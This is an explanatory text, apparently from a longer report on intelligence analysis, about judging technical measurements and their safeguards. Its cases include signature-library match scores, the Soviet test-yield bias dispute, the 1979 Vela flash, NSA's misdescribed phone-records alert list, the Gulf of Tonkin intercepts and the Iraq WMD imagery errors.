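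Overlapping entries cause trouble even when the library is complete. Adjusting the maximum distance cannot separate the fishing boat from the missile battery in the table, because the intercept is a plausible signal from either. The analyst needs another measurement, such as the transmitter's position or the way its beam sweeps. Some receivers can also pick up tiny irregularities that a radar's components add to its pulses, which may distinguish one radar from others of the same model. Lum described an Air Force project of this kind in 1998. The project could not use the existing emitter databases because older, less precise receivers had recorded them. An entry thus describes an object as a particular instrument measured it, and a better instrument may need new entries.

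The object may also be in a condition that nobody recorded. In the paint example, suppose rain halves the paint's extra brightness in the second band and leaves the first band unchanged. A pixel full of wet paint then scores 0.53, about the same as a pixel half full of dry paint. An analyst who reads the score as a measure of area would conclude that the vehicle was half its real size, and a detector with a threshold of 0.6 would miss it. Acoustic signatures have similar problems. Lum reported on a ground sensor that used a library of them to tell a Humvee from a tank or a missile launcher. A broken exhaust or an unusual load could make a vehicle sound different from its library entry.

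Mislabelled references are the hardest to notice because they can produce excellent matches. If two radars stood side by side when a collector first recorded a signal, and an analyst attributed it to the wrong one, every later intercept of that signal will match the entry closely and carry the wrong name. Ten such matches can all repeat a single mistake. Raising the threshold doesn't help, so somebody has to compare the entry with evidence from outside the library, such as a photograph of the radar taken while it was transmitting, or calibrate the system against a known event.

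A label can also identify the equipment correctly but mislead analysts about who owns it. The Department of the Air Force sorts emitters by user, with red for hostile forces, blue for the US military, grey for other foreign militaries and white for non-hostile civilian users. Under its manual, a system may have more than one colour. If the United States sells a radar to a friendly country that later turns hostile, the same basic system is both blue and red, and analysts may be able to identify the exact model from its pulses without learning much about who is operating it.

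### What an analyst can learn from a match score

If a report gives only a match score, the all-source analyst learns that the measurement resembles a library entry according to some formula. She cannot read the score as a probability. A matched-filter score of 0.94 does not mean a 94 percent chance that the material is present, and she cannot interpret a distance of 1.1 unless she knows the formula and the spreads.

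Even the ranking of candidates can mislead. In the radar example, the fishing boat has the smaller distance, but it also has the larger spread in frequency, so its signals are less concentrated around any one value. If the spreads are standard deviations of independent normal distributions, the intercept is only 1.02 times as probable from the fishing boat's radar as from the missile battery's. The measurement barely distinguishes between them, so the answer depends, as with the voice match, on how likely each source was beforehand. With the same distance of 1.1, the chance that a fishing boat sent the signal is about 98 percent where fishing radars are 50 times as common as battery radars, and about even where the two are equally common.

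A larger library also makes a false match more likely. Suppose that each of 1,000 wrong entries has a one-in-1,000 chance of passing the test by accident. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one wrong entry will pass is 63 percent. A match found by searching the whole library is therefore weaker evidence than an equally good match with the one radar that specialists already expected from other intelligence.

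Analysts may not know to ask about any of this. In *Making the Most of MASINT and Advanced Geospatial Intelligence*, a paper for the Marine Corps staff college, Lynn (2012) described a gap between the scientists who understand these techniques and the analysts who need their results. She wrote that intelligence customers had difficulty stating exactly which measurements would answer their questions, and that the scientists often knew less about how to present the data to decision-makers.

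In a few lines, a technical specialist could supply most of what the score leaves out: the second-best candidate, whether the library entry was measured or modelled and under what conditions, and the rate of wrong matches in tests on comparable signals. For the intercept in the table, the specialist might write, "Best match is a civilian navigation radar; a coastal missile battery's radar fits about equally well." An all-source analyst would need the same information about a score from a learned classifier.

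## How measurements are calibrated and what happens when a result is disputed

A calibration made in one place may not hold in another. American seismologists had this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they estimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests with formulas fitted mainly to explosions in Nevada.

The size of an explosion mattered because the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1974, limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both governments considered themselves bound by the limit before then. An analyst assessing Soviet compliance would receive a yield in kilotons, but could not tell from that number how much it depended on the bomb and how much on the rock beneath Nevada.

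### From a seismic wave to a yield

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for Congress, describes the estimate in three steps. Seismologists first calculate a magnitude, usually from P waves, the pressure waves that reach distant stations first. They divide the height of the largest wave by its period, take the logarithm, and add a correction for distance. Next they adjust the magnitude for the geology of the test site. Finally they convert it into a yield with the formula for a straight line:

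m = a + b log Y

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10. Seismologists find a and b by fitting a line to the magnitudes of explosions with known yields. Evernden and Marsh wrote in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (1987) that the United States had published enough yields to fit the line accurately for Nevada. The Soviet Union had announced only a few, so American seismologists had no comparable line for its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

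The constants that the US government used were still classified in 1988. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a published formula for each site:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose a Soviet test has a magnitude of 6.1. The Nevada formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, a yield of about 490 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.20, a yield of about 160 kilotons. Depending on the formula, the same signal suggests either a flagrant violation or a test so close to the limit that measurement error could account for the excess. The Nevada formula dates from 1981 and the Semipalatinsk formula from 1992, too late to be used in the dispute.

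The formulas differ because the rock beneath the two test sites differs. Nevada is geologically young, and the rock deep under its test site is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock in Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid, and transmits the wave well. The same bomb would therefore register a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, by about half a unit at low yields and 0.4 units at 150 kilotons. As with the radar threshold in spiky clutter, nobody could have found the error by checking the calculation, because the formula was correct for Nevada.

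Collecting more data of the same kind would not have helped either, because averaging cannot remove an error that pushes every reading in the same direction. It can reduce the random error that arises when local geology focuses or scatters the waves, making individual stations disagree. In one of the Office of Technology Assessment's examples, combining three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, gives an estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.5.

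A sign of the difference had appeared as early as 1960, when Soviet negotiators reported that a 660-ton chemical explosion had generated a seismic signal as large as 5 kilotons would have produced under the conditions of Rainier, the first contained underground nuclear test in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter rejected the report because the Soviets had supplied no details to confirm it. His objection was reasonable, but it left the discrepancy unexplained. Khalturin and colleagues consider the report understandable given what seismologists now know about the two regions.

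Seismologists could investigate the difference without visiting Semipalatinsk because surface waves largely bypass the hot rock. If two explosions produce equal surface waves but the one in Nevada produces weaker P waves, the rock probably absorbed more of the Nevada P waves on their way down. A comparison published in 1972 found this pattern between North American and Eurasian explosions. For the Nevada and Soviet test sites, the gap was 0.3 to 0.4 units. Measurements of heat flow and of other seismic waves also pointed to hot rock under the western United States. An explosion can distort surface waves by releasing stress already stored in the ground, which makes them less reliable for this comparison, but seismologists can often detect the distortion from the pattern of the waves.

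### The charge of Soviet cheating

The US government adjusted for geology by subtracting a "bias correction" from Soviet magnitudes before converting them. The dispute was over how much to subtract. The table applies four possible corrections to a magnitude of 6.1 and then converts each result with the published Nevada formula.

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Inferred yield |
|---|---|
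| None | 490 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 280 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 180 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 160 kilotons |

Each extra tenth of a magnitude unit in the correction lowers the estimated yield by about a quarter. Evernden had described the regional bias to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in a 1977 report. Over the following decade, panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the government raised it several times. The government set its figure by averaging different researchers' estimates, most of which were indirect. People who agreed about the hot rock could therefore still disagree about the size of the correction, and so about whether the Soviets were cheating.

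In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. One argument was that the largest Soviet tests had P-wave magnitudes well above those of 150-kiloton American tests, though this would also be expected if the Soviets were observing the limit in colder rock. Another was that the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk had grown markedly about two years after the treaty was signed, suggesting that the Soviets had first tested up to the limit and then begun to exceed it. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a similar pattern had occurred in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviets might have moved their largest tests there from Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic.

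With some choices of method and correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit. About as many American tests did by the same method. Some such results are unavoidable because, if a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, random error will put about half of the estimates slightly above the limit. Using a correction of 0.35, the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues estimated that the six largest tests at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons. They had chosen 0.35 to make the P waves agree with the surface waves, so their result was not an independent check on the correction.

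The treaty's protocol required each side to provide geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions for each geologically distinct testing area. However, the protocol would take effect only after ratification, and the Senate held back partly because of doubts that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. Without ratification, neither side had to provide the data that might have resolved those doubts. Even after ratification, the treaty gave the United States no way to verify the yields the Soviets reported.

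### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the two governments addressed this problem by each letting a team from the other measure one of its explosions on site, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Seismologists recorded the same explosions from a distance.

The American on-site method, called CORRTEX, needs no assumption about the deep rock. Engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes and short-circuits the cable as it advances, and instruments at the surface record how quickly the cable's working length shrinks. Since a larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, engineers can calculate the yield if they know the properties of the nearby rock. CORRTEX served as the reference measurement, but engineers put its uncertainty at a factor of 1.3 for tests above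 50 kilotons.

The Soviet explosion gave seismologists an independently measured yield to compare with a magnitude from Semipalatinsk. A later estimate based on P waves put the yield at 112 kilotons. One explosion can fix one point on the line relating magnitude to yield but not the line's slope, and a calibration may not hold even a short distance away. Ringdal (1989) compared magnitudes with yields that Soviet scientists had published for older tests. After allowing for yield, he found a difference of 0.13 magnitude units between explosions in the southwest and northeast of one testing area at Semipalatinsk. Under the Semipalatinsk formula, that difference is enough to make a 100-kiloton test look like a 150-kiloton test. Later estimates of the difference were smaller.

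As van der Vink and Paine recount, the Senate consented unanimously to the treaty on 25 September 1990, after negotiators had added extensive verification protocols. By 1997, according to the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring*, cooperation between Russian and American seismologists had made yields known at the major test sites and established the curves for medium-sized explosions. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), a conference abstract, reports that a newly fitted relation for one part of Semipalatinsk closely matches yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s. Those yields came from an interested party, but the on-site measurement of 1988 did not depend on trusting it. Seismologists no longer have reason to interpret a magnitude of 6.1 at Semipalatinsk as a yield of 490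 kilotons.

### The Vela satellite's double flash

On 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded two flashes of light over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces such a pair. The fireball brightens as it grows, then dims as its surface cools, while the shock front around it hides the hotter gas inside. As the front expands and cools further, it becomes transparent, and light from the interior produces the second flash. Wright and De Geer (2017), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, write that the second flash lasts about 100 times as long as the first and carries 99 percent of the energy. They add that natural events might imitate the brightness or the timing, but not both.

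The satellite orbited at about 110,000 kilometres and carried two sensors called bhangmeters to detect such flashes, one more sensitive than the other. Each used a silicon photodiode to record how the light changed over time, starting when both its brightness and its rate of increase passed preset levels. In the September signal, the light reached its minimum after about 5 milliseconds and its second peak after about 53. The timing suggested a small explosion, and later modelling gave a yield of one or two kilotons.

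According to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006), the satellites had detected 41 earlier double flashes, 12 of them with Vela 6911, and other data had confirmed every one as a nuclear explosion. If each detection had the same independent chance of being false, that record would still be compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a chance as high as about 7 percent. Lightning, cosmic particles and sunlight had also triggered the sensors hundreds of thousands of times. Most of those signals were easy to recognise, but specialists could not explain a small group that they called the "zoo". Counts of this group range from about 70 to several hundred.

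The two sensors disagreed about the second flash. Their readings always differed because they had different sensitivities, but for a distant source the relationship between the two readings should have stayed the same. The first flash followed this rule and the second did not. The light could have come from something close to the satellite, since the sensors were about 30 centimetres apart and had slightly different views of nearby objects.

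President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, appointed a panel of eight scientists under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its task, set out in *Nuclear Explosion Panel*, was to consider natural causes, a malfunction, and any data that might corroborate an explosion. In January, Press (1980) reported in *South Atlantic Event* that the panel could not decide. Investigators had obtained clear corroboration for every earlier nuclear signal, and the panel gave great weight to its absence in this case. No other satellite had recorded the flash, though cloud or a limited field of view could explain that. Aircraft sent to collect debris had found none.

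By its final report in May, the panel thought the signal was probably not nuclear. In *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*, Press (1980) gave the director of central intelligence a summary of the panel's reasons: there was no persuasive corroboration, earlier non-nuclear signals had some of the same features, and the signal had discrepancies that no known explosion had shown. The panel suggested that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. Press added that if the system had failed, it had "failed safe" by producing a false alarm instead of missing an explosion. He urged agencies to keep their detection thresholds low enough to produce an occasional false alarm.

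Richard Garwin, who sat on the panel and later co-wrote the analysis of North Korea's 2006 test, recalls in *More from a Ruina-panel Member* (2019) that he first offered odds of two to one in favour of an explosion. He changed his mind after seeing many of the zoo signals and a plot of one sensor's readings against the other's, on which the September signal stood apart. He denies that anyone pressed the panel for a particular answer. Wright and De Geer cite a press report that another member went from four to one in favour to four to one against. That shift implies that the member judged the evidence the panel reviewed to be 16 times as probable without an explosion as with one.

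Many government specialists came to the opposite conclusion. Scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia, the nuclear weapons laboratories, judged the signal consistent with a small explosion, as did the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the Naval Research Laboratory. A senior DIA official called the panel's report a "white-wash". SRI International, a contractor, calculated that two meteoroids passing the satellite would produce such a signal about once in a billion years. The DIA put the probability that a single meteoroid had caused it below one in 100 billion. These figures rule out particular meteoroid scenarios, but nobody had modelled in detail the cloud of debris that the panel proposed. Press told the director of central intelligence that the weapons laboratories had found no physical explanation for the discrepancy between the sensors.

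### The missing reference explosions

Declassified documents later revealed a weakness in the comparison the panel relied on. A memory fault in Vela 6911 had erased the second half of every sensor record between July 1972 and March 1978. The satellite had last captured a complete record of a known explosion in June 1972. After the fault cleared, it detected only one confirmed explosion before September 1979, and that flash was too faint to trigger the less sensitive sensor. Engineers therefore had no recent example of how the two sensors should compare during the second flash, which was the part in dispute.

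Laser tests showed both sensors working normally. But a laser pulse lasted about a millisecond and had a single peak, so it could not reproduce the later part of a nuclear signal. Such a test can confirm that a sensor responds to light without showing how it behaves throughout a nuclear explosion.

Wright and De Geer suspect that background light distorted the sensors' readings of the second flash. The sensors normally compensated for sunlight reflected from the Earth and parts of the satellite, but they stopped compensating once a flash triggered them. As the satellite turned, the background light then added to the signal or reduced it. In earlier explosions this usually became noticeable after about 100 milliseconds, and the panel's plot left out everything after that. Tests in late 1979 showed the effect starting after 10 to 20 milliseconds, and in one case after only 2. It tended to be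 larger in the more sensitive sensor. If it started that early on 22 September, it could have distorted the readings, though nobody has shown that it did.

Wright and De Geer also argue that the meteoroid explanation fits the satellite badly. Only 6 of its 24 solar-panel faces adjoined the side that held the sensors, and most of the debris from an impact there would have flown away from the sensors' view. No other signal in the zoo had a first flash that looked so much like a nuclear one on both sensors. But the nuclear explanation also needs special assumptions. To match the slow rise of the first flash, modellers had to assume that several tonnes of material surrounded the bomb, as on a barge, and no single model comfortably fitted both sensors' records. Wright and De Geer conclude that an explosion is probable but do not completely exclude a rare non-nuclear signal.

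Evidence from outside the satellite might have settled the matter. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018) uses radioactive iodine and underwater sound to support the case for a small nuclear test. The iodine-131 came from the thyroids of sheep slaughtered in southeastern Australia in October and November 1979. It has a half-life of about eight days, so no laboratory can measure those samples again. Hydrophones recorded the sound, but the Naval Research Laboratory's full analysis remains classified. Garwin wishes the panel had seen it, and thinks the timing of the sounds could be decisive if outside scientists could study the details. The National Security Archive's *Vela Incident* (2016) describes a debate that was still open, including over whether Israel had conducted a test with South African help.

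### Why only one dispute ended

In both disputes, specialists used their knowledge of the physics to decide what to check. Seismologists compared P waves with surface waves because they knew that the two take different paths. Satellite experts looked for nearby debris and stray background light because they knew these could cause two sensors to give different readings. But they could not determine from this knowledge how large either effect was, which was what they disagreed about.

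Seismologists could answer the question at Semipalatinsk by measuring a new explosion of about the right size at the right place. The equivalent for Vela 6911 would have been a small atmospheric explosion, observed by the same ageing satellite in roughly the same condition. The only atmospheric test after the incident was a Chinese explosion of about 700 kilotons in October 1980, and no public record shows whether the satellite detected it. A detector trained on examples can face the same difficulty if conditions change and nobody can obtain new cases with known answers.

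Disputes over data from a single sensor still occur. In February 2026 a US official, Yeaw, said a seismic signal the United States attributes to a secret Chinese test was almost certainly an explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, told Connecticut Public (2026) that the ratios of the seismic waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and only one station had recorded it, so he thought a natural event was still possible.

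An all-source analyst cannot settle such a disagreement herself, but she can ask when the instrument last made a complete record of a known event of the same kind. By September 1979, Vela 6911 had not made such a record for more than seven years.

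## Who vouches for an output, and cases in which the safeguards failed

An all-source analyst who cannot inspect a method depends on other people having checked it. Intelligence agencies test systems before using them, employ specialists who can go back to the raw data, and name officials who are responsible for a method. They also attach caveats to reports, take analysts' questions, and correct or recall reports that turn out to be wrong. Courts and legislators recheck some of the work. Most of this happens in secret, so the best public evidence on whether it works comes from failures serious enough to prompt an investigation.

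### Acceptance testing

Before anyone relies on a new system, engineers can run it on cases with known answers and compare its behaviour with its written requirements. These tests give an analyst an error rate, or at least reason to believe that the system matches its description. Agencies publish little about such tests. One of the few detailed accounts concerns an NSA programme that collected phone records in bulk, where the thorough check came three years after the system went into use.

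From May 2006, under orders of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, phone companies gave NSA records of the numbers, times and durations of calls, but not the conversations. Analysts could search the stored records only from a number that they had reasonable grounds to associate with certain terrorist groups. They traced that number's contacts, then the contacts of those contacts, for up to three steps. A separate process compared incoming records with an "alert list" and notified analysts of any match. NSA told the court that every number on the list had met the standard for suspicion. In January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list (11 percent) had met it.

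Counting the entries on the list would have revealed a discrepancy, even to someone who didn't know how the software worked. NSA had told the court that the list held 27,090 numbers in November 2008. The agency's director explained in a declaration filed with the U.S. government's *Memorandum of US* (2009) that this figure was the number of approved entries in a different table, which listed every number NSA had assessed against the standard, whether or not it had passed.

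The first repair also went wrong. In an internal review of the programme, NSA (2009) reported that between 20 and 24 January, staff had mistakenly used the roughly 27,000 approved numbers from the other table as the new alert list. About 600 were American numbers that NSA's lawyers had never reviewed, although the rules required it. Forty-six of those generated alerts before NSA shut the process down.

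For the review, engineers, lawyers and operational staff drew a diagram of the whole data flow. They divided it into 8 main components and 248 smaller ones, compared them with 93 requirements, and found nine further areas of concern. NSA also installed a control that blocked searches from unapproved numbers. Staff tested the control by entering queries and watching the results, checking its functions separately and together, and reading the logs. Internal audits of searches made after 17 March found no further violations. The testing seems to have worked, though the evidence is NSA's own and covers about three months. The testing also concerned whether NSA had permission to make a search, not whether the records were accurate.

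### Responsible officials and people who understand the system

A designated authority gives analysts someone to hold responsible and, ideally, someone who can explain the method. The Department of Defense's *Measurement and Signature Intelligence (MASINT)* (2009) makes the director of the DIA the department's manager for the discipline. An office under the director sets mandatory standards, oversees training and certification, and sends liaison officers and other experts to the people who use MASINT. The training requirement addresses the lack of formal training that Pentagon inspectors had found in 1997. However, the standards are meant to help systems work together and agencies share information, and none of the office's listed duties mentions error rates. Analysts can use the instruction to find out whom to ask about a method, but that person may not know how often the method is wrong.

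Many NSA officials were responsible for the agency's phone-records programme, including lawyers, managers and an inspector general. But the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told the court in a declaration that there was "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the programme's system architecture. He thought this had probably contributed to the false description of the alert list.

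The misunderstanding arose because the court had restricted access to "the archived data", a phrase that people at NSA normally used for data already stored for analysts, not for data still arriving. The staff who designed the alert process therefore believed they could compare incoming records with any number that interested them, as long as they applied the stricter standard before searching the stored data. An NSA lawyer approved their procedures on 25 May 2006, after adding a reminder of that standard.

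In August a lawyer in the same office drafted the agency's first report to the court and mistakenly wrote that every number on the alert list had met the standard. He asked colleagues to make sure everything in the draft was "absolutely true". The main reviewer on the operational side thought the description was legally correct because the lawyers had written it and had already approved the procedures. The operational staff were relying on the lawyers to interpret the order, and the lawyers expected them to correct any technical mistake. The false description appeared in every report to the court until January 2009.

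People had designed each part of this system and could presumably explain the part they worked on, but the whole was opaque, in Humphreys's sense, to everyone at the agency. The group that drew the diagram in 2009 remedied this by combining what different specialists knew, rather than by finding one person who could understand all of it. NSA blamed the earlier problems on a "basic lack of shared understanding" among technical, legal, operational and oversight staff.

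This does not mean that the programme's intelligence was false. Alexander stated that no report had been based on a number that failed the standard. But NSA had misdescribed its own system to a court for more than two years, although by the government's account nobody intended to deceive. An all-source analyst usually has much less power than a court to demand an accurate description.

### Specialists with access to the raw data

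If a specialist can go back to the original recording or measurement, an analyst can ask them whether a report goes beyond the evidence. In the Gulf of Tonkin affair, almost nobody made that check in time. On the night of 4 August 1964, the American destroyers *Maddox* and *Turner Joy* reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them. President Johnson ordered air strikes, and Congress gave him broad authority to use force in Southeast Asia.

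In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, the NSA historian Robert Hanyok drew on 122 relevant signals intelligence reports and translations, most of which earlier accounts had not used. He concluded that no attack took place that night. The North Vietnamese navy was salvaging two boats damaged in a real clash with the *Maddox* on 2 August.

The first mistake began at a Marine Corps listening station at Phu Bai in South Vietnam. Staff there intercepted part of a message telling boats to prepare for "military operations", and sent a highest-priority alert stating that the operation was planned against the American ships. The intercepted part named no target, and nobody had intercepted the rest. The Vietnamese phrase, *hanh quan*, can also mean a long march or movement, which for a boat could be a voyage. A Navy station at San Miguel in the Philippines translated the same intercept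 and treated it as a report about refuelling. Because San Miguel's version went out two priority levels lower, it appeared about two hours after the destroyers had stopped firing. By then the commander at sea had already acted on the alert, believing it contained actual North Vietnamese plans.

The second mistake occurred at NSA headquarters. That afternoon, Washington time, the agency issued a translation in which a North Vietnamese sender claimed to have shot down two planes and "sacrificed two ships". Officials took it as an account of the battle that had just ended. Hanyok compared it with what San Miguel had reported from the field and found three problems:

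- NSA had joined two messages into one. The second had its own North Vietnamese message number, so it was not a continuation of the first.
- San Miguel's version of the first message had the sender losing "two comrades", not two ships.
- The message was ready for transmission about an hour after the destroyers opened fire. Somebody had already had to write it and encrypt it by hand, and Hanyok argues that the information had also come from another station. The sender had therefore probably composed it at about the time the shooting began.

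The first message fits the fighting of 2 August, in which the North Vietnamese fired at aircraft and suffered casualties. According to Hanyok, observers near the coast were probably describing distant American flares and gunfire in the second message.

A linguist who had the field reports and checked the times could have found most of this on the day. The NSA team handling the crisis probably had fewer than ten people, working shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of its linguists had left language school only a year or two earlier. Several were unsure which battle the message described. They used the time of the intercept to decide, in what Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss". The team sent out the translation without warning readers that they had been unsure.

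Even Hanyok could not check how "comrades" became "ships", because the decrypted Vietnamese text is missing from NSA's archives. Louis Giles, the agency's policy director, replied to him in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). Giles agreed that there had been no attack and found the argument about the two messages convincing, but he denied that NSA had skewed or withheld its intelligence. He wrote that the CIA, the DIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had received all the intelligence the agency produced. He also wrote that many other original texts from the period are missing, and that NSA's rules, "then, as now", allowed staff to destroy raw intercepts once they had issued the final report. Hanyok's answer, *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006), appeared in NSA's own journal.

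If Giles is right about the distribution, the affair reflects worse on this safeguard, because readers in several agencies would have had the field reports and the combined translation still prevailed. His point about destroyed intercepts matters for any technical report. Xenon from a nuclear test inevitably decays, but an agency can choose to keep a recording. Once it destroys the recording, later specialists can check the report's wording only against other reports.

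The translation's influence on the decision to retaliate is less certain. Johnson had approved a strike by two in the afternoon, about half an hour before NSA issued the translation. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told senators in 1968 that the intercepts had not been the deciding factor. But when he and the Joint Chiefs reviewed the evidence before the planes took off, they listed five reasons for believing the attack had happened, and two came from that single translation.

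### Caveats in reports

Analysts who lack access to the raw data can still make good use of a report if its author explains how it might mislead them. ODNI now asks for such explanations in its standards. In 2002, analysts of Iraq's chemical weapons lacked a crucial explanation of this kind, which concerned neither faulty cameras nor misidentified objects.

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. The WMD Commission, the presidential commission that later investigated this error, set out the agencies' reasoning in its *Case Study*. Satellite images showed a distinctive type of tanker truck, the "Samarra type", at ammunition depots. Iraq had regularly used such trucks with chemical weapons in the 1980s, so analysts inferred that the depots were moving chemical weapons. Because they saw the trucks so often, they also inferred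 that Iraq had already supplied the weapons to its forces. From this they concluded that it must have restarted production within the past year.

Analysts began to notice the increase in activity in March 2002, the same month the United States expanded its satellite coverage of Baghdad and suspected weapons sites. Over 2001 and 2002, the number of images devoted to Iraq's suspected weapons programmes more than doubled. Not all of the analysts knew this, and the commission found that they had not realised the apparent increase in activity might have come from the additional photography.

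The arithmetic is simple. If trucks are present at a depot for a fixed share of the time, the expected number of sightings is

sightings = number of images × share of the time that trucks are present

Suppose trucks are at a depot one day in five. Ten images taken on different days will show them about twice, and 25 images about five times. Sightings rise by 150 percent although activity at the depot has not changed. An analyst who knows the number of images can divide by it and see that the rate is still 20 percent. If nobody photographed the site before March, she cannot calculate an earlier rate. The Al Musayyib barracks, one of the sites that mattered most to the judgment, had not been regularly observed before then because nobody had linked it to chemical or biological weapons.

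The WMD Commission concluded that the collectors had failed to explain the change in photography and the analysts had failed to understand it, so neither could tell how much of the activity was new. It did not claim that the extra photography explained the whole increase. A one-line caveat might have been enough: "Coverage of this site began in March 2002; earlier activity is unknown."

The commission also criticised analysts for building one inference on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the three inferences from the trucks to renewed production has an 80 percent chance of being right if the previous one is right. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent. Each step would count as "likely" on ODNI's present scale, but the conclusion would have only about an even chance of being right. In 2002 the agencies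 admitted to having "little specific information" about Iraq's stockpile, but still estimated it at between 100 and 500 tons.

After the invasion, imagery analysts re-examined Al Musayyib using inspectors' findings and interviews with former commanders, and concluded that the activity there had been ordinary maintenance and logistics. Investigators inspected two of the 11 suspect sites in depth and found no chemical munitions at either.

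ODNI issued the first versions of ICD 203 and ICD 206 in 2007. Under the current rules, an analyst describing her sources can record a change in satellite coverage, but only if the collecting agency has told her about it. No public evidence establishes how consistently agencies tell analysts about such changes.

### A channel for analysts' questions

An analyst can obtain a missing caveat by asking for it. The WMD Commission thought such questions so important that it urged President Bush, in the letter introducing its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), not to accept any important assessment without "sharp questioning". It wanted agencies to have to explain exactly how they had reached their assessments.

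The Iraq analysts could have asked the imagery agency how often it had photographed Al Musayyib in 2001. They had no particular reason to think of the question, because the images themselves did not show that the agency was photographing the site more often. Relying on analysts to ask therefore works poorly when only the collectors know that something has changed. Collectors have to announce changes in coverage, sensors or software without being asked.

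Secrecy can also keep analysts from questioning a source. In the summer of 2002, one human source was reporting on Iraq's chemical, nuclear, biological and missile programmes. Iraq kept such programmes separate, so one person was unlikely to have access to all of them. Nobody noticed this problem because each analyst saw only the reports on his own subject. The same could easily happen with a technical source, for instance if analysts on three subjects each received a result from the same faulty sensor.

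On 6 August, two days after the supposed attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, a DIA representative told NSA that McNamara found NSA's latest summary of the evidence insufficient. NSA then discovered that it had no intercepts from the period leading up to the supposed attack, and asked its field stations for anything they had. The listening team aboard the *Maddox* replied within about five hours that it had no Morse code intercept that proved an attack. Its voice intercepts contained only signal checks between two unidentified stations.

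The question sent through the channel was clear, and the answer was accurate and unwelcome. But the air strikes had already taken place, and the answer did not change NSA's position. A classified chronology that the agency completed in October still treated the attack as real. It did not mention that the usual North Vietnamese orders and tracking reports were missing, although American stations had intercepted plenty of both during the real attack on 2 August.

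### Correction and recall

To correct a report, the agency must discover the mistake, identify which reports depended on it, and tell everyone who read them. An analyst who can count on the agency to do this has good reason to rely on reports when she hasn't heard of any problem with them.

NSA failed to withdraw Phu Bai's alert on 4 August 1964, even though Phu Bai issued a correction at almost the moment the destroyers opened fire. This second report indicated that the damaged boats, one of which the alert had named, were waiting for a tow. In a later summary, NSA suggested that other boats from a base further south might have carried out the attack. Those boats carried no torpedoes, and Hanyok calculated that they would have had to travel at nearly 70 miles per hour, 58 percent above their top speed.

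The agency did better six weeks later. On 18 September two other American destroyers fired on what they took to be hostile boats in the same waters, and searchers found no wreckage. San Miguel then sent an alert that North Vietnam planned to attack the ships on the evening of 20 September. NSA corrected it the same day, noting that the intercept could equally well refer to an attack on South Vietnamese raiders. Johnson did not retaliate for the September incident, though nobody has shown that the correction influenced him.

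Intelligence agencies did a poor job of recalling unreliable reports around the time of the Iraq war. The DIA distributed reports from a human source whom officials later found to be a fabricator. His information still appeared in the October 2002 estimate and, almost a year after that finding, in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations. The WMD Commission blamed the DIA and the lack of a uniform rule requiring agencies to recall or reissue such reports. The CIA broke off contact with another source, an Iraqi chemist, in March 2003 and began recalling his reports that month, but did not finish until February 2004.

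Both sources were people, but a faulty sensor would put readers in the same position. Technical reports can also prove to be of little use when reviewed, even if no one has withdrawn them. Before the war, agencies cited more than two dozen signals intelligence reports as evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its chemical weapons programme. A later review found that only a handful contained anything an analyst could use.

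To recall the right reports, an agency needs a record of where each piece of information came from, and NSA sometimes lacked one. Until February 2009, one of its search tools returned a single summary for each phone number, including the number of calls and contacts and the dates of the first and last calls. The tool combined the court-restricted records with records that NSA had collected under other authority, without labeling which was which. Some analysts used restricted records without knowing it. If half of the records behind such a summary had later proved faulty, a reader could not have worked out what the rest showed.

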